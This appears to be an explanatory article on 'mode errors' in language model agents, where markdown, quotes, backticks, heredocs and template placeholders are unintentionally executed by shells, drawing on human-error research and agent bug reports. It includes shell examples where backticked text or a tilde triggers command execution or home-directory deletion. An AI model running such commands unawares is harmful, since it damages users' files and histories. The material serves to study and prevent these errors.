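# Mode confusion between prose and execution in language model agents

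## Modes, slips and mistakes in human error research

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to do work on a computer, such as editing files and running commands, and to report back. The model writes prose for people and commands for machines, and the same characters often mean different things in the two. When the model writes as if for a person but its text goes to a machine, or the reverse, it makes what psychologists and interface designers call a mode error. People were making this kind of error at keyboards and in cockpits long before language model agents existed.

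A small example involves Git, a program with which software teams record changes to their code. Every recorded change, or commit, carries a short message. An agent that has just taken the date out of a log file's header might record the change like this:

```
git commit -m "Remove `date` from the log header"
```

Chat models write much of their prose in markdown, a light formatting language in which the backticks around "date" mark it as code. But this line goes to Bash, a shell, which is a program that runs typed commands. In Bash, backticks inside double quotes mean "run the enclosed text as a command and put the output here", a feature called command substitution. Because `date` is a command, Bash runs it, and the project's history now contains a message like "Remove Sat Dec 5 10:14:02 UTC 2026 from the log header". Git reports success. The damage here is trivial, but it would not have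 been if the message had mentioned a command that deletes files.

People make the same mistake. Eren (2023), in *A reminder to use single quotes when writing commit messages*, notes that programmers can easily use backticks to set off a function's name, and that double quotes disable many of the shell's other expansions but still allow command substitution, so the shell runs the text between the backticks as a command.

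A programmer who types that line may never have heard of command substitution, or may know it well but have been thinking of the message as prose. The two errors look identical on the screen but need different remedies, and most of the vocabulary for distinguishing them comes from research on human error.

### What counts as a mode

Larry Tesler worked on text editors at Xerox PARC and later at Apple. His paper *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste* defines a mode as a state of the user interface that lasts for a while, does not belong to any particular object, and has no role except to place an interpretation on what the user enters. Caps lock is a simple example, because all it does is make letter keys produce capitals.

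An earlier version of the definition, also attributed to Tesler, adds the condition that a mode affects the interpretation of later input "without obvious indication". Reed (1986) quoted it in *Modelessness (Was porting UNIX applications to the mac)*, during a Usenet argument about whether Macintosh software was really "modeless". Another programmer had argued that dialog boxes and pull-down menus were all modes, so the word processor MacWrite had many little modes while the Unix editor vi had two big ones. Reed thought this was nit-picking. Under Tesler's wording, a dialog box in the middle of the screen is not a mode, because the user can plainly see it.

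Jef Raskin, another Apple designer, moved the condition from the screen to the user's head. In *The Humane Interface* he calls an interface modal with respect to a given gesture when two things hold:

- the current state of the interface is not the user's locus of attention, meaning the thing the user's mind is on at that moment;
- the interface will respond to the gesture in one of several different ways, depending on that state.

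Whether an interface is modal therefore depends on the user's attention. The same editor can be modal for someone absorbed in a paragraph but not for someone who has just switched it into command mode on purpose. An indicator light does not prevent mode errors by itself, because it may be on and in plain view while the user attends to something else.

In all of these definitions, a mode is a state of a system that determines how the system interprets the same input. A mode error is then an action that would be right in one mode but is performed in another. Raskin's condition is best read as an account of when to expect such errors. In the commit message, the gesture is the backtick, and where the text is going determines whether the response is "format this as code" or "run this".

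### Norman's theory of slips

Donald Norman, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, gave the first detailed explanation of why competent people make such errors. His *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) draws on roughly 1,000 incidents, about 200 from his own collection and the rest from other sources, including the British psychologist James Reason, wartime-era literature on pilot error, and official accident reports. Norman defines a slip as performing an action the person did not intend. He gives no percentages for the different kinds of slip because observers are selective about what they write down. These incidents are therefore good evidence that a kind of slip exists, but not of how common it is.

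The theory has three components:

- **Schemas.** A schema is an organised unit of memory that can direct an action. A high-level "parent" schema corresponds to the intention (drive home) and calls on "child" schemas for the parts (brake, turn, follow the road).
- **Activation.** Each schema has an activation level. Many are active at once, because most activities take time and people pursue several together.
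- **Triggering.** An active schema does not act until the situation matches its trigger conditions. The match need not be exact: a highly active schema can fire on a rough match.

For a skilled action, a person has to specify only the parent schema, and the rest runs largely by itself. This lets people drive and talk at the same time, but it also allows errors. Norman gives the example of driving to the fish store along a route that is almost the same as his route home. He needs an additional schema to trigger at the junction where the two routes split. If its activation has faded by then, he follows the better-learned route and arrives home without the fish.

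Slips can therefore start when a person forms the intention, when schemas become active, or when they fire. Capture errors start at activation. A habit replaces the action the person intended because the two sequences are similar and the habit is much better practised. William James described absent-minded people who went upstairs to change for dinner, took off one garment after another and ended up in bed. One of Norman's informants, who had been playing cards, counted pages at a copying machine as "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King."

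Description errors arise earlier, when the person forms the intention. The person means the right thing but specifies it too loosely, and so acts on a similar object that also fits the description. For example, someone puts the lid of the sugar bowl on the coffee cup, or throws a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which was in a different room.

Mode errors also arise in the intention, but the act itself is correctly specified. Norman took the name from text editors with one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In his worst case, a user of an experimental editor tried to insert the word "edit" while the system was in command mode, which deleted the entire manuscript and then made the deletion impossible to undo. Norman does not name the editor or explain how four letters could do this, but the story is usually told about Bravo, an editor at Xerox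 PARC. In Bravo's command mode, *e* selected everything, *d* deleted the selection, *i* began an insertion, and *t* was the text inserted. The insertion was now the latest change, so undo could no longer reverse the deletion.

The user meant to type "edit" and typed it correctly. In such cases, as Norman puts it, "the fault lies in specification of the situation". The person classifies the situation wrongly and then does what that classification calls for.

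Calling this a slip is slightly odd under Norman's definition, because the user intended to press those four keys, though not to give a command. Norman excludes faulty goals, faulty decisions and faulty problem solving from slips, but includes errors in classifying the situation. This works well enough for a user who knows that the editor has two modes and has lost track of which is on, but less well for one who does not know that there are two.

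The categories also overlap. Reason had reported a person who picked up a ringing office telephone and bellowed "Come in" at it. Norman, who thought most slips had several causes, lists this as a mode error but adds that it looks partly like a description error and could also be a capture error.

In Norman's account, a person notices a slip by comparing what happened with what should have happened, which only works if both are specified at the same level. He describes a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the wing mirror but asked for the window instead. The passenger was baffled, so the driver repeated the request several times. The driver's self-monitoring could check that "window" was pronounced properly, but not that it was the wrong word. A mode error is hidden in the same way. A typist who watches the keys sees *e*, *d*, *i*, *t* go down correctly. Only the system's response can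 reveal the problem, and in the "edit" case that response was the loss of the manuscript.

### A case outside computing: Strasbourg, 1992

Norman mentioned aircraft autopilots in passing, along with digital watches, as devices whose displays and buttons change meaning with the mode. Eleven years later, on the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The aircraft had been descending at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800.

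The autopilot could control a descent in two ways. In flight path angle mode the pilot set a slope in degrees, and "3.3" meant a normal approach at the angle the captain had announced in his briefing. In vertical speed mode the pilot set a rate, shown in hundreds of feet per minute, and "33" meant a dive of 3,300 feet per minute. Both modes used the same knob and the same small window. The only differences on the panel were the decimal point and the letters that named the mode, which were a third the size of the numerals.

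Retellings tend to present the mode error as settled. In Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, it is simply a fact that the crew did not notice which mode they were in. The US regulator's summary, the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, is more careful but still has the investigators calling the error "highly probable". The investigators' own wording, in the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), is weaker than either. They could not establish with certainty why the aircraft descended so fast, and they kept three explanations open:

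- The crew believed the autopilot was in angle mode when it was in vertical speed mode. They had forgotten to change it, or had muddled which settings went together, or had pressed the wrong button (an identical one, for showing altitude in metres, sat right next to the knob). The commission called this "quite probable".
- The crew knew the autopilot was in vertical speed mode and dialled "33" anyway, mechanically, because that was the number from the briefing. The commission called this "quite probable" as well.
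- The equipment failed, either in the mode button or in the link that passed the chosen value to the autopilot. The commission thought this "not very probable" in its analysis and "very improbable" in its conclusions.

Mode confusion is one of two explanations that the commission rated about equally, so the accident is weaker evidence for it than its reputation suggests. That may make it a better teaching case. Under either human explanation, the crew dialled "33" in vertical speed mode, which would have been right in the other mode. But only the first explanation involves Norman's misclassified situation. If the crew knew the mode and carried over a stale number, a larger and brighter mode indicator would have shown them something they already knew. An unambiguous number format would have helped in both cases, and the manufacturer later adopted one. According to the FAA, the window now shows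 "-3300".

The crew also had about 45 seconds to notice. The vertical speed display should have turned amber. The captain saw the airspeed rising and put out the airbrakes 28 seconds before impact, apparently without asking why it was rising. Both pilots were busy aligning the aircraft laterally with the approach path. Because the autopilot was following its instructions perfectly, the crossed bars on the main guidance display were centred, which to a pilot means that all is well. As with Norman's driver, the check compared the act with a specification that was itself wrong.

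Other crews have made similar errors. Using incident reports, investigators from the Ministry of Transport and Tourism estimated that crews make mode-selection errors that they fail to notice for some time about once per 100,000 flying hours, and warned that such figures are always too low. In two similar incidents, a ground proximity alarm, which the Air Inter aircraft lacked, alerted the crew that they were not in the descent mode they thought they were in.

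### Slips, lapses and mistakes

James Reason became interested in error in the early 1970s, when a cat started howling for food while he was making tea and he spooned cat food into the teapot. Darby (2014) retells the story in *Error Messages*, a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, and describes the scheme that Reason went on to develop. Reason defines an error as a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to reach its goal without the intervention of chance. A pedestrian struck by falling space debris has made no error, but a golfer whose bad shot bounces off a tree onto the green has still played badly.

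When a plan is sound but the actions depart from it, the error is a slip or a lapse. A slip is an action other than the one intended. A lapse is usually a failure of memory, such as a dropped step or a forgotten purpose. One of Norman's informants, for example, stood staring into the refrigerator, wondering why he was there. When the actions follow the plan exactly but the plan is wrong, the error is a mistake.

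Reason combined this with a scheme by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who distinguished skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based levels of performance. Slips happen at the skill-based level, where people run through routines with little conscious control and without sensing a problem. Mistakes happen once a person has noticed a problem and is trying to solve it. They are rule-based when the person applies a ready-made solution badly or applies one that does not suit the case, and knowledge-based when the person has to work out a solution because no ready-made one exists.

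Mode errors are mostly classed as slips. Darby describes the skill-based level in terms close to Norman's: a distraction confuses people about the context, and they then carry out a routine that is right for some other situation. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) uses a simpler test, whether the person knows how to do the task properly, and by that test a mode error can be a slip or a mistake. A pilot who knows both descent modes but forgets to switch has had a lapse, followed by a slip. A pilot who misunderstands which vertical setting goes with which heading setting, a possibility that the Strasbourg investigators also listed, has made a mistake, even though the number in the window is the same. Bolton also calls the finer distinctions within Reason's class of slips "fuzzy", though still useful.

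The distinction between slips and mistakes matters because they call for different remedies. According to Bolton, designers use Reason's scheme to identify what causes an error and then shape the system around that cause. Someone who knows the rule but slips gains little from hearing it again. It helps more to change the conditions, for example with controls that look and feel different, a system state that is hard to overlook, or a check at the moment of action. Norman wrote design rules for this purpose in 1983. Someone whose plan is wrong needs information, such as training, a better procedure or a colleague who knows more, and will carry out the wrong plan even on a well-designed panel.

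Reason thought mistakes were much harder to detect than slips, because it is often unclear what the right plan would have been, and people may still disagree about it afterward. Mode errors mostly count as slips, and people rarely dispute one once it is pointed out. But like someone following a bad plan, a person who makes a mode error gets no warning from their own actions.

Whether any of this applies to a language model depends partly on how the agent is built. A model may or may not "know" a rule in the sense that Bolton's test requires.

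### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces more text, a fragment of a word at a time. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself. An agent adds a harness, which is ordinary software that passes the model's output to tools and returns the results to the model.

1. The harness gives the model the user's request, the conversation so far and a description of the tools available, one of which runs Bash commands.
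2. The model writes. Some of the output is prose, which the harness displays to the user. Some of it is a tool call, which is structured output that the harness executes instead of displaying. A tool call often takes the form of JSON, a common notation for data:

```
{"command": "git commit -m \"Remove `date` from the log header\""}
```

3. The harness reads the JSON, takes out the command and hands it to Bash.
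4. Bash applies its own rules. It runs `date`, inserts the output, strips the quotation marks and starts Git with whatever text is left.
5. The harness collects what Git prints and adds it to the conversation, and the model continues from there.

A parser is any program that assigns meaning to characters by fixed rules, and this short line passes through more than one. The JSON parser treats a backtick as an ordinary character but requires a backslash before each inner double quote. Bash treats the backticks as command substitution, so Git never receives them. If the model then tells the user in prose that it has removed `date` from the header, the backticks are markdown again.

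A person using vi changes mode by pressing a key, whereas a model in an agent changes mode by writing the text that opens a tool call, which sends the text after it to a machine. The model produces prose and commands in one continuous stream, a few words apart. It gets some feedback, because Git normally prints the first line of the new commit message when it confirms the commit, so the model can notice the stray date there.

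## How markdown, quotes and templates change meaning when executed

This variant of the earlier commit message is short enough to follow character by character from the model to Git:

```
git commit -m "Fix `date` handling"
```

### From the model to Git

As before, the model puts the command in a JSON tool call:

```
{"command": "git commit -m \"Fix `date` handling\""}
```

The model has to escape the inner double quotes and write a backslash as `\\` and a line break as `\n`. Dollar signs, apostrophes and backticks don't need escaping. The JSON here is valid even though the command inside it is wrong.

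The harness decodes the JSON and gets the original line back. In the older tool that OpenAI's *Local shell* documents, OpenAI's service only returns the command, and a program on the user's side runs it. Such programs differ in how they do this. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QuoteBench*, a benchmark of Bash commands written by language models, inspected the source code of six public agent systems and found six arrangements:

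- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts a shell and gives it the whole string as an argument (`shell -c`).
- SWE-agent sends the string to a Bash session that stays open between commands.
- LangChain writes it to a shell's standard input.
- Terminal-Bench sends it to an interactive shell as keystrokes, as if someone were typing.
- AutoGen saves the generated code in a temporary file and runs the file.
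- OpenHands splits the line into words and starts the program directly, with no shell.

These differences do not matter for most commands, but they affect how some characters are handled. Without a shell, nothing runs `date`, and a pipe between two programs would not work either. In an interactive Bash shell, `!` is also special. If the agent's message is "Remove !important from the stylesheet", Bash tries to replace `!important` with an earlier command beginning with "important", finds none and rejects the line with an error. The same line works when run with `bash -c`, where this feature, called history expansion, is normally off.

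Bash comes next. According to GNU's *Double Quotes*, a page of the official Bash manual, double quotes make every character literal except the dollar sign, the backtick, the backslash and, when history expansion is on, the exclamation mark. The backticks therefore keep their effect, and Git records this message:

```
Fix Sat Dec 5 10:14:02 UTC 2026 handling
```

Git attaches no meaning to backticks or dollar signs. Sites that display the history add a few rules of their own. GitHub, for example, turns `#12` into a link to issue 12.

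The word "date" is unusual because it is both a natural thing to write about and the name of a program. Most names that programmers put in backticks are functions or files. An engineer's note, *zSH Backtick Execution* (2025), describes a double-quoted commit message that mentioned `build.yml`. The shell was zsh, the default on Macs, which follows the same rule as Bash here. It looked for a program called build.yml, printed "command not found" and then ran Git anyway, with a gap in the message where the file name belonged. An agent in this position sees the error, but also Git's confirmation and an exit code of zero, which by convention means success.

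### Five ways to supply the same message

Whether the backticks survive depends on how the command delivers the text.

| How the command supplies the message | What Bash does with the text | What Git records |
|---|---|---|
| Double quotes | Runs `date` | Fix Sat Dec 5 10:14:02 UTC 2026 handling |
| Single quotes | Leaves it alone | Fix \`date\` handling |
| Heredoc with an unquoted marker | Runs `date` | Fix Sat Dec 5 10:14:02 UTC 2026 handling |
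| Heredoc with a quoted marker | Leaves it alone | Fix \`date\` handling |
| Message file | Never receives it | Fix \`date\` handling |

Single quotes look like the obvious choice, and for this message they are enough. But as the Bash tutorial *Quoting characters* explains, a single-quoted string cannot contain a single quote, even after a backslash. An apostrophe is the same character, and English prose is full of them:

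```
git commit -m 'Don't call `date` twice'
```

Here the apostrophe in "Don't" closes the string. The last quotation mark then opens a new string that never ends, so Bash reports a syntax error and runs nothing. A message with two apostrophes fails in a stranger way, because the quotation marks balance again:

```
git commit -m 'Don't call `date` if it isn't needed'
```

The agent used single quotes to prevent command substitution, but the apostrophe in "Don't" closes the quotes early. Bash therefore passes Git the message "Dont" and treats the remaining words as file names. It also runs `date`, because the backticks are now outside the quotes. Git stops because the project has no file named "call".

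The usual way to put an apostrophe in a single-quoted shell string is to close the string, add an escaped apostrophe and open the string again: `'Don'\''t call'`. In a JSON tool call, the backslash needs a second backslash, so the model has to write `'Don'\\''t call'`. If it leaves out the extra backslash, a strict JSON parser rejects the whole call because `\'` is not a valid JSON escape.

A heredoc avoids the trouble with apostrophes. It is shell syntax for multi-line text, and it starts with a marker that the writer chooses, often EOF:

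```
git commit -F - <<EOF
Fix `date` handling
EOF
```

The option `-F -` makes Git read the message from its standard input. Apostrophes and double quotes are ordinary characters inside a heredoc, but backticks may trigger command substitution. According to GNU's manual page on redirection, Bash leaves the heredoc's lines unchanged if any part of the opening marker is in quotes. Otherwise, it performs variable expansion, command substitution and arithmetic expansion on all of them. The command above therefore records the date, while the same command with `<<'EOF'` in its first line records the intended message.

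Quoting a heredoc's opening marker is a clear example of a mode. The two quotation marks determine how Bash reads every line of the heredoc, possibly hundreds of them, and nothing on those lines shows whether the marker was quoted. If an agent quotes the marker and also puts a backslash before each backtick to be safe, the backslashes will appear in the published text.

The message file avoids all of these problems if the model writes it with a file-editing tool and then runs `git commit -F message.txt`. The text passes only through the JSON parser, and Bash receives only the file name. If the model creates the file with `echo` or `cat`, it still has to choose how to quote the text.

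### Other symbols and other parsers

The table below compares eight symbols. The examples in its last column are Jinja, a template engine common in Python projects; Razor, a template engine from Microsoft; and the skill files of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Symbol | Markdown | Bash | PowerShell | JSON string | Template engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtick | Starts or ends inline code | Runs the enclosed text, except in single quotes | Escapes the next character, except in single quotes | Ordinary | Ordinary in Jinja; runs a command after `!` in skill files |
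| `$` | Ordinary; mathematics in some dialects | Inserts a variable, or a command's output with `$( )` | Inserts a variable, or an expression's value with `$( )` | Ordinary | Ordinary in Jinja; starts an argument such as `$1` in skill files |
| `~` | Strikethrough when doubled | Home directory, at the start of an unquoted word | Home directory, at the start of a path | Ordinary | Joins two values inside a Jinja tag |
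| `#` | Heading, at the start of a line | Comment, at the start of an unquoted word | Comment, at the start of an unquoted word | Ordinary | Comment in Jinja, written `{# #}` |
| `@` | Ordinary; notifies a named person on GitHub | Ordinary, except in forms such as `$@` | Starts an array, a table or a multi-line string | Ordinary | Ordinary in Jinja; starts code in Razor |
| `{{ }}` | Ordinary | Ordinary in most positions | One block of code inside another, if unquoted | Ordinary | Inserts the value of an expression |
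| `\n` | Ordinary, so both characters appear | A backslash and an n inside quotes; only the n outside them | A backslash and an n | A line break | Ordinary in Jinja page text |
| Code fence (three backticks) | Starts or ends a block of code | An empty command, then the start of another | An escaped backtick, then an escape for the next character | Ordinary | Ordinary in Jinja; runs its contents in skill files if `!` follows |

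PowerShell, the modern Windows shell, gives the backtick a third meaning. Microsoft's documentation describes it as the escape character. In double-quoted strings, a backtick followed by n produces a new line, one followed by b a backspace, and one followed by f a form feed. The example message comes out of PowerShell as "Fix date handling", without its formatting, but no command runs. A message about a variable called `name` is damaged more, because PowerShell turns the first backtick and the n into a line break and leaves "ame" at the start of the next line. If the message ends with a word in backticks, the last backtick escapes the closing quotation mark and the string never ends. Microsoft also notes that PowerShell treats curly quotation marks as straight ones, so a typographic apostrophe copied from prose can close a single-quoted string, which it cannot do in Bash.

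An agent on Windows may run commands in Bash or PowerShell. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's PowerShell tool is on by default on Windows machines that lack Git Bash, a version of Bash for Windows. Anthropic announced support for such machines in its release notes for week 18 of 2026. The shell available to the agent, and therefore the meaning of a backtick, can depend on what the user has installed.

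The sequence `\n` can cause errors that are easy to miss, because a JSON parser turns it into a line break while Bash leaves it unchanged inside double quotes. Suppose a model writes a commit message with a blank line between the title and the body. If it writes the gap as `\n\n` in the tool call, the JSON parser produces real line breaks and Git gets a well-formed message. If it writes `\\n\\n`, the parser turns each pair of backslashes into one, Bash passes the result on unchanged, and the project history shows a literal `\n\n` between the title and the body. The extra backslash is needed when a model writes a line of Python such as `print("done\n")` to a file. With only `\n` in the JSON, the file would contain a real line break inside the quotation marks, and Python would reject it.

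Some programs interpret escape sequences themselves, after earlier parsers have processed the text. The shell command `printf`, for instance, converts `\n` in its first argument to a line break. Choosing the right number of backslashes therefore requires knowing every parser the text passes through, including the program that finally receives it.

### Templates

A template engine replaces markers such as `{{ name }}` with values in text that is mostly meant for people. This causes problems when the text is about the markers themselves. If an agent writes a help page that tells users to type `{{ name }}`, and the website renders its pages with Jinja, the marker disappears from the published page because Jinja replaces unknown names with an empty string by default.

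Agents also read templates, such as skills in Claude Code. A skill is a markdown file of instructions that the software loads when a task calls for it. Although the file looks like prose, the harness makes two kinds of substitution before the model receives the text, according to Anthropic's documentation. If the file contains an exclamation mark followed by a command in backticks, as in `` !`git status` ``, the harness runs the command and inserts the output in its place. It does the same for a code fence that opens with an exclamation mark. It also replaces `$ARGUMENTS`, `$0`, `$1` and so on with whatever the user typed after the skill's name.

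A price in a skill can be misread as a placeholder for an argument. In a skill that includes the sentence "Refunds above $1.00 need approval", `$1` stands for the second argument. If a user starts the skill with the arguments "invoice march", the model receives "Refunds above march.00 need approval". If the user gives only one argument, the harness leaves the text unchanged, so the skill's writer could test it several times without seeing the fault. Anthropic's remedy is to write `\$1.00`. With two backslashes, the harness still substitutes the argument and leaves both backslashes in the text.

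The model cannot catch these errors by reading carefully, because it receives only the finished text. The same file can also behave differently elsewhere. Anthropic notes that the command placeholders do not work in the claude.ai chat or through its API, where `` !`git status` `` is just text.

One user ran into the command placeholder by accident. brandonwie.dev's *zsh Backtick Evaluation in Claude Code Skills* (2026) describes a skill file with a key to some symbols, which ended like this:

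```
`!` (fixed)
3. Add entry to `{PATH}/CHANGELOG.md`:
```

Every time the skill ran, it produced the errors "command not found: fixed" and "command not found: 3." The author concluded that Claude Code passes whole skill files through zsh, and advised readers to treat them as close to shell code.

The documented placeholder explains the errors better. The exclamation mark in the key is directly followed by a backtick, which is how a command placeholder begins, and the next backtick is on the following line. Everything between the two backticks becomes the command. The shell tries to run "fixed" from the first line and "3." from the second, which produces those two errors in that order. However, according to Anthropic's current documentation, the exclamation mark only counts at the start of a line or after a space, and here it comes after a backtick. This explanation therefore requires the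 software to have applied a looser rule in March 2026. It is also unclear why the file worked on a colleague's machine.

### Reports from users

Users have reported agent failures at most of the points where we would expect them based on the rules. These reports come from bug trackers, forums and instruction files, so they document individual failures or problems that annoyed someone enough to write an instruction about them.

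**Markdown in command-line arguments.** Pull requests and issue comments are written in markdown, and agents often post them with `gh`, GitHub's command-line program. Li and colleagues cite issue 29619 in Claude Code's public tracker, titled "Avoid shell quoting issues when passing markdown to cli tools like gh". A guide by re-cinq for agents that use such tools gives the example of a comment whose body, in double quotes, contains a build command in backticks. The shell runs the build and puts its output in the comment. In another of the guide's examples, a pull request description in an unquoted heredoc mentions `$HOME` and `$(whoami)`, so it would reveal the user's home directory and account name.

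The same guide points out that agents routinely quote from issues and pull requests written by other people. If one of these contains a command in backticks and the agent repeats it inside double quotes, the shell runs a stranger's command on the agent's machine. This is the one failure in this group with serious consequences.

**Heredocs on remote servers.** In issue 48317 of the same tracker, a user complains that Claude repeatedly gets the escaping wrong when it writes files to remote servers, and needs several attempts. It is easy to see how a model could know the heredoc rule and still fail:

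```
ssh server "cat > notes.md <<'EOF'
Run `date` first
EOF"
```

The marker is correctly quoted, but the local Bash reads everything after `ssh server` as one double-quoted string, in which apostrophes are ordinary characters. It therefore runs `date` on the local machine and sends the result to the server. The quoted marker stops the server's shell from expanding the text, but the text is already wrong by then. QuoteBench's experiments use the same arrangement to measure how an extra shell affects commands.

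Heredocs can also fail with one shell and a correctly quoted marker. Awesome Copilot, a collection of instructions for GitHub's coding assistant, includes a rule that forbids agents in VS Code from writing files with heredocs, quoted or not. Its stated reason is that tab characters in the text trigger the terminal's completion feature and corrupt the file. This is consistent with a harness that sends commands as keystrokes, because an interactive shell acts on a tab before parsing the line. The rule includes no measurements and may reflect one version of the editor.

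**Over-quoting.** Models also make the opposite error and turn syntax into text. Issue 20875 in Codex's tracker is titled "Tool-contract ambiguity: exec-command cmd lets models over-quote shell operators". An operator is a symbol such as the pipe, `|`, which sends one program's output to another. It loses that function in quotes, so `ls '|' wc -l` makes `ls` try to list files named "|" and "wc". The phrase "Tool-contract ambiguity" suggests a reason. A field named "cmd" could hold either a line for a shell to parse or a list of words to pass to a program, and the two need different quoting.

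A user of rtk, a program that runs other commands on an agent's behalf, caught a similar case. In *Claude fails to use `rtk proxy` because of quotes* (2026), Claude Code ran this:

```
rtk proxy 'head -50 app/Models/Domaine.php'
```

The quotes made the command a single word, so rtk looked for a program with that entire name and found none. The same quotes would have been right after `bash -c` or `ssh server`, so this is a fairly clear example of an action suited to one context but performed in another. The user asked whether the instructions to Claude should be clearer or whether rtk should remove the quotes itself.

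**Windows syntax in Bash.** Windows users discard a command's output by redirecting it to `nul`, while Unix users redirect it to `/dev/null`. In *What the heck is a `\\.\nul` path*, the Windows developer Rick Strahl describes a growing number of crashes in his text editor when it listed folders containing a file named "nul". Windows reserves that name and normally blocks such files from being created. In December 2025, several readers told him that Claude Code had created theirs. One of them, Michael Christiansen, explained that the agent runs its commands in Git Bash but writes `> nul` because it is running on Windows, which creates the file.

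Bash has no device called "nul". Under GNU's rules, redirecting output to a file that does not exist creates it, so the output goes into a new file named "nul" and the command reports no error. The redirection was valid in Bash and the file name was the Windows part, so another reader was wrong to attribute the problem to using Unix-style redirection on Windows. Strahl never reproduced the crash, so the link between his logs and Claude Code rests on his readers' experience.

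Other teams have found the same file, however. *Add Windows Command Line Best Practices to AGENTS.md* (NachoEchevarria, 2025) added a rule against redirecting to `nul` to the agent instructions for a project at the software company Datadog, citing issue 4928 in Claude Code's tracker. The failure was also reported in Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, where a forum post titled *LLM Generates Undeletable NUL Files in Workspace* describes it happening with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

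**Code fences in the wrong place.** A misplaced code fence can cause errors even when no shell is involved. The developers of dotCMS, a content management system, used several models to review code and post their comments on GitHub. Their prompt showed the desired layout inside a code fence, which was meant only to mark where the example began and ended. A Qwen model treated the fence as part of the example and copied it, so GitHub displayed the whole review as raw text. Other models given the same prompt formatted their reviews correctly, according to wezell (2026), who fixed the prompt.

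Nested code fences also cause mistakes, for people as much as for models. To show three backticks in markdown, a writer has to enclose them in at least four. Atlassian's bug report *Code suggestions with triple-backticks (```) in the suggested text leaks out* describes a code review tool that breaks this rule. When a suggested change contains a fence, that fence closes the suggestion early, and the rest of the change appears in the comment as ordinary text.

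**Shell variables in other languages.** Models sometimes write `$TMPDIR`, the shell's variable for the temporary folder, in a Python or JavaScript program, where it does not have that meaning. OpenClaw's developers saw this often enough in their open-source agent to add a check for it before a script runs. The change note, *Agents/Tools*, mentions scheduled jobs that kept failing for this reason.

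### What QuoteBench's survey covers

Li and colleagues assembled the most systematic collection of such cases to prepare for their benchmark. They took 86 incidents from their own sessions with coding agents, 50 with Codex and 36 with Claude. They also screened 412 public reports and read 34 in full. Of those 34, they kept 17, set aside 10 as harness faults, and excluded 7 as out of scope.

To count, a report had to describe a command that the model itself had written for Bash or a similar shell. The failure had to concern literal text or arguments, someone had to be able to check the result by looking at the final state of the files, and the report had to include enough of the command to identify the cause. The authors grouped the causes into mechanisms:

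- quotation marks, dollar signs and backticks in text that should have stayed literal;
- spaces, wildcards and leading dashes in file names;
- small languages embedded in a command, such as search patterns;
- a second shell, as in the `ssh` example, which accounts for five of the 17 public reports;
- confusion about the form in which the harness expects the command.

One benchmark task based on the survey asks the agent to write a file containing a backslash, `date` in backticks, `$(pwd)`, single and double quotation marks, and a line break. If the agent passes this text to `echo` in double quotes without escaping it, Bash runs `date`, replaces `$(pwd)` with the path of the current folder, and treats the first inner double quote as the end of the string.

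The survey shows which mechanisms occur but, as it acknowledges, not how often. The 412 reports came from a search of issue trackers, so 17 out of 412 is not an error rate. People report only the failures they notice, so the survey probably misses many commit messages with a stray date in them. The split between Codex and Claude doesn't show which agent is worse, because it depends on how much the researchers used each.

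Calculating an error rate would require a count of all the commands that agents run. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington collection of agent sessions, contains 423,280 shell calls, which gives an idea of the scale. Claude ran an average of 5.6 programs per call and Codex 1.5, so the two also differ in how much shell syntax they write per call. These figures measure how much text passes through a shell, but not how much of it goes wrong.

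The ten harness faults are a reason for caution about the rest of the evidence, because a command that the software damaged looks to a user much like one that the model wrote badly. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code lists a fix for a fault in which the Bash tool mangled exclamation marks in piped commands, including filters for `jq`, a program that searches JSON data. The model had written the filter correctly, but a user who saw only the error would have had good reason to blame the model. NIST's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail*, a disputed entry in the US vulnerability database, attributes the commit-message error to Claude Code's source code, where double quotes around a file path failed to stop command substitution.

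## Text taken for commands, and commands left as text

Most of the failures described so far are commands that the model wrote incorrectly. A user's casual remark can also become part of a command, and a command can end up as text that nothing runs. A large experiment tested how remarks become commands, but it lacked an important control. The evidence on commands left as text comes mostly from engineers debugging one family of models.

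### Emoticons read as code

An emoticon is a face or gesture made from ordinary keyboard characters, such as `:-)`. Emojis have their own character codes, but emoticons share their characters with file paths, wildcards and operators. *False Friends in the Shell* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models confuse emoticons with this syntax.

Jiang and colleagues open with an example of an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. A user had it run some tests, one of which created a folder called "tmp". The user then thanked it and asked it to delete the folder, ending the message with a tilde to sound relaxed. In Bash, `~` stands for the user's home directory, so the agent issued a command to delete the home directory and everything in it. They also cite a social media post about real damage of this kind. In their survey of 60 professional developers, 14 had used emoticons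 with a coding model, two of them daily.

They built the test in five steps:

1. They took a public collection of about 62,000 emoticons and kept the 20,522 that share symbols with Bash, Python, JavaScript or the database language SQL.
2. They described 21 scenarios, such as deleting files, filtering a database query or removing containers.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each scenario into five tasks and wrote three versions of each: a single message, a conversation with unrelated history, and a conversation in which the confusing symbol had already come up in its technical sense. The last message always ended with a placeholder.
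4. GPT-5.1 checked the resulting 315 templates for coherence, and 263 passed.
5. They replaced the placeholders with emoticons that contained suitable symbols, favouring those that looked most like code. This produced 3,757 cases.

Six models answered every case five times, for a total of 112,710 responses. Software checked whether each response contained valid code, and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether the code did the same thing as a reference answer.

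| Outcome | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same effect as the reference answer | 68,750 | 61.0% |
| Valid code with broader or different side effects | 20,552 | 18.2% |
| Valid code that did less than the reference, or only read data | 18,984 | 16.8% |
| Invalid code | 3,938 | 3.5% |
| Request for clarification | 486 | 0.4% |

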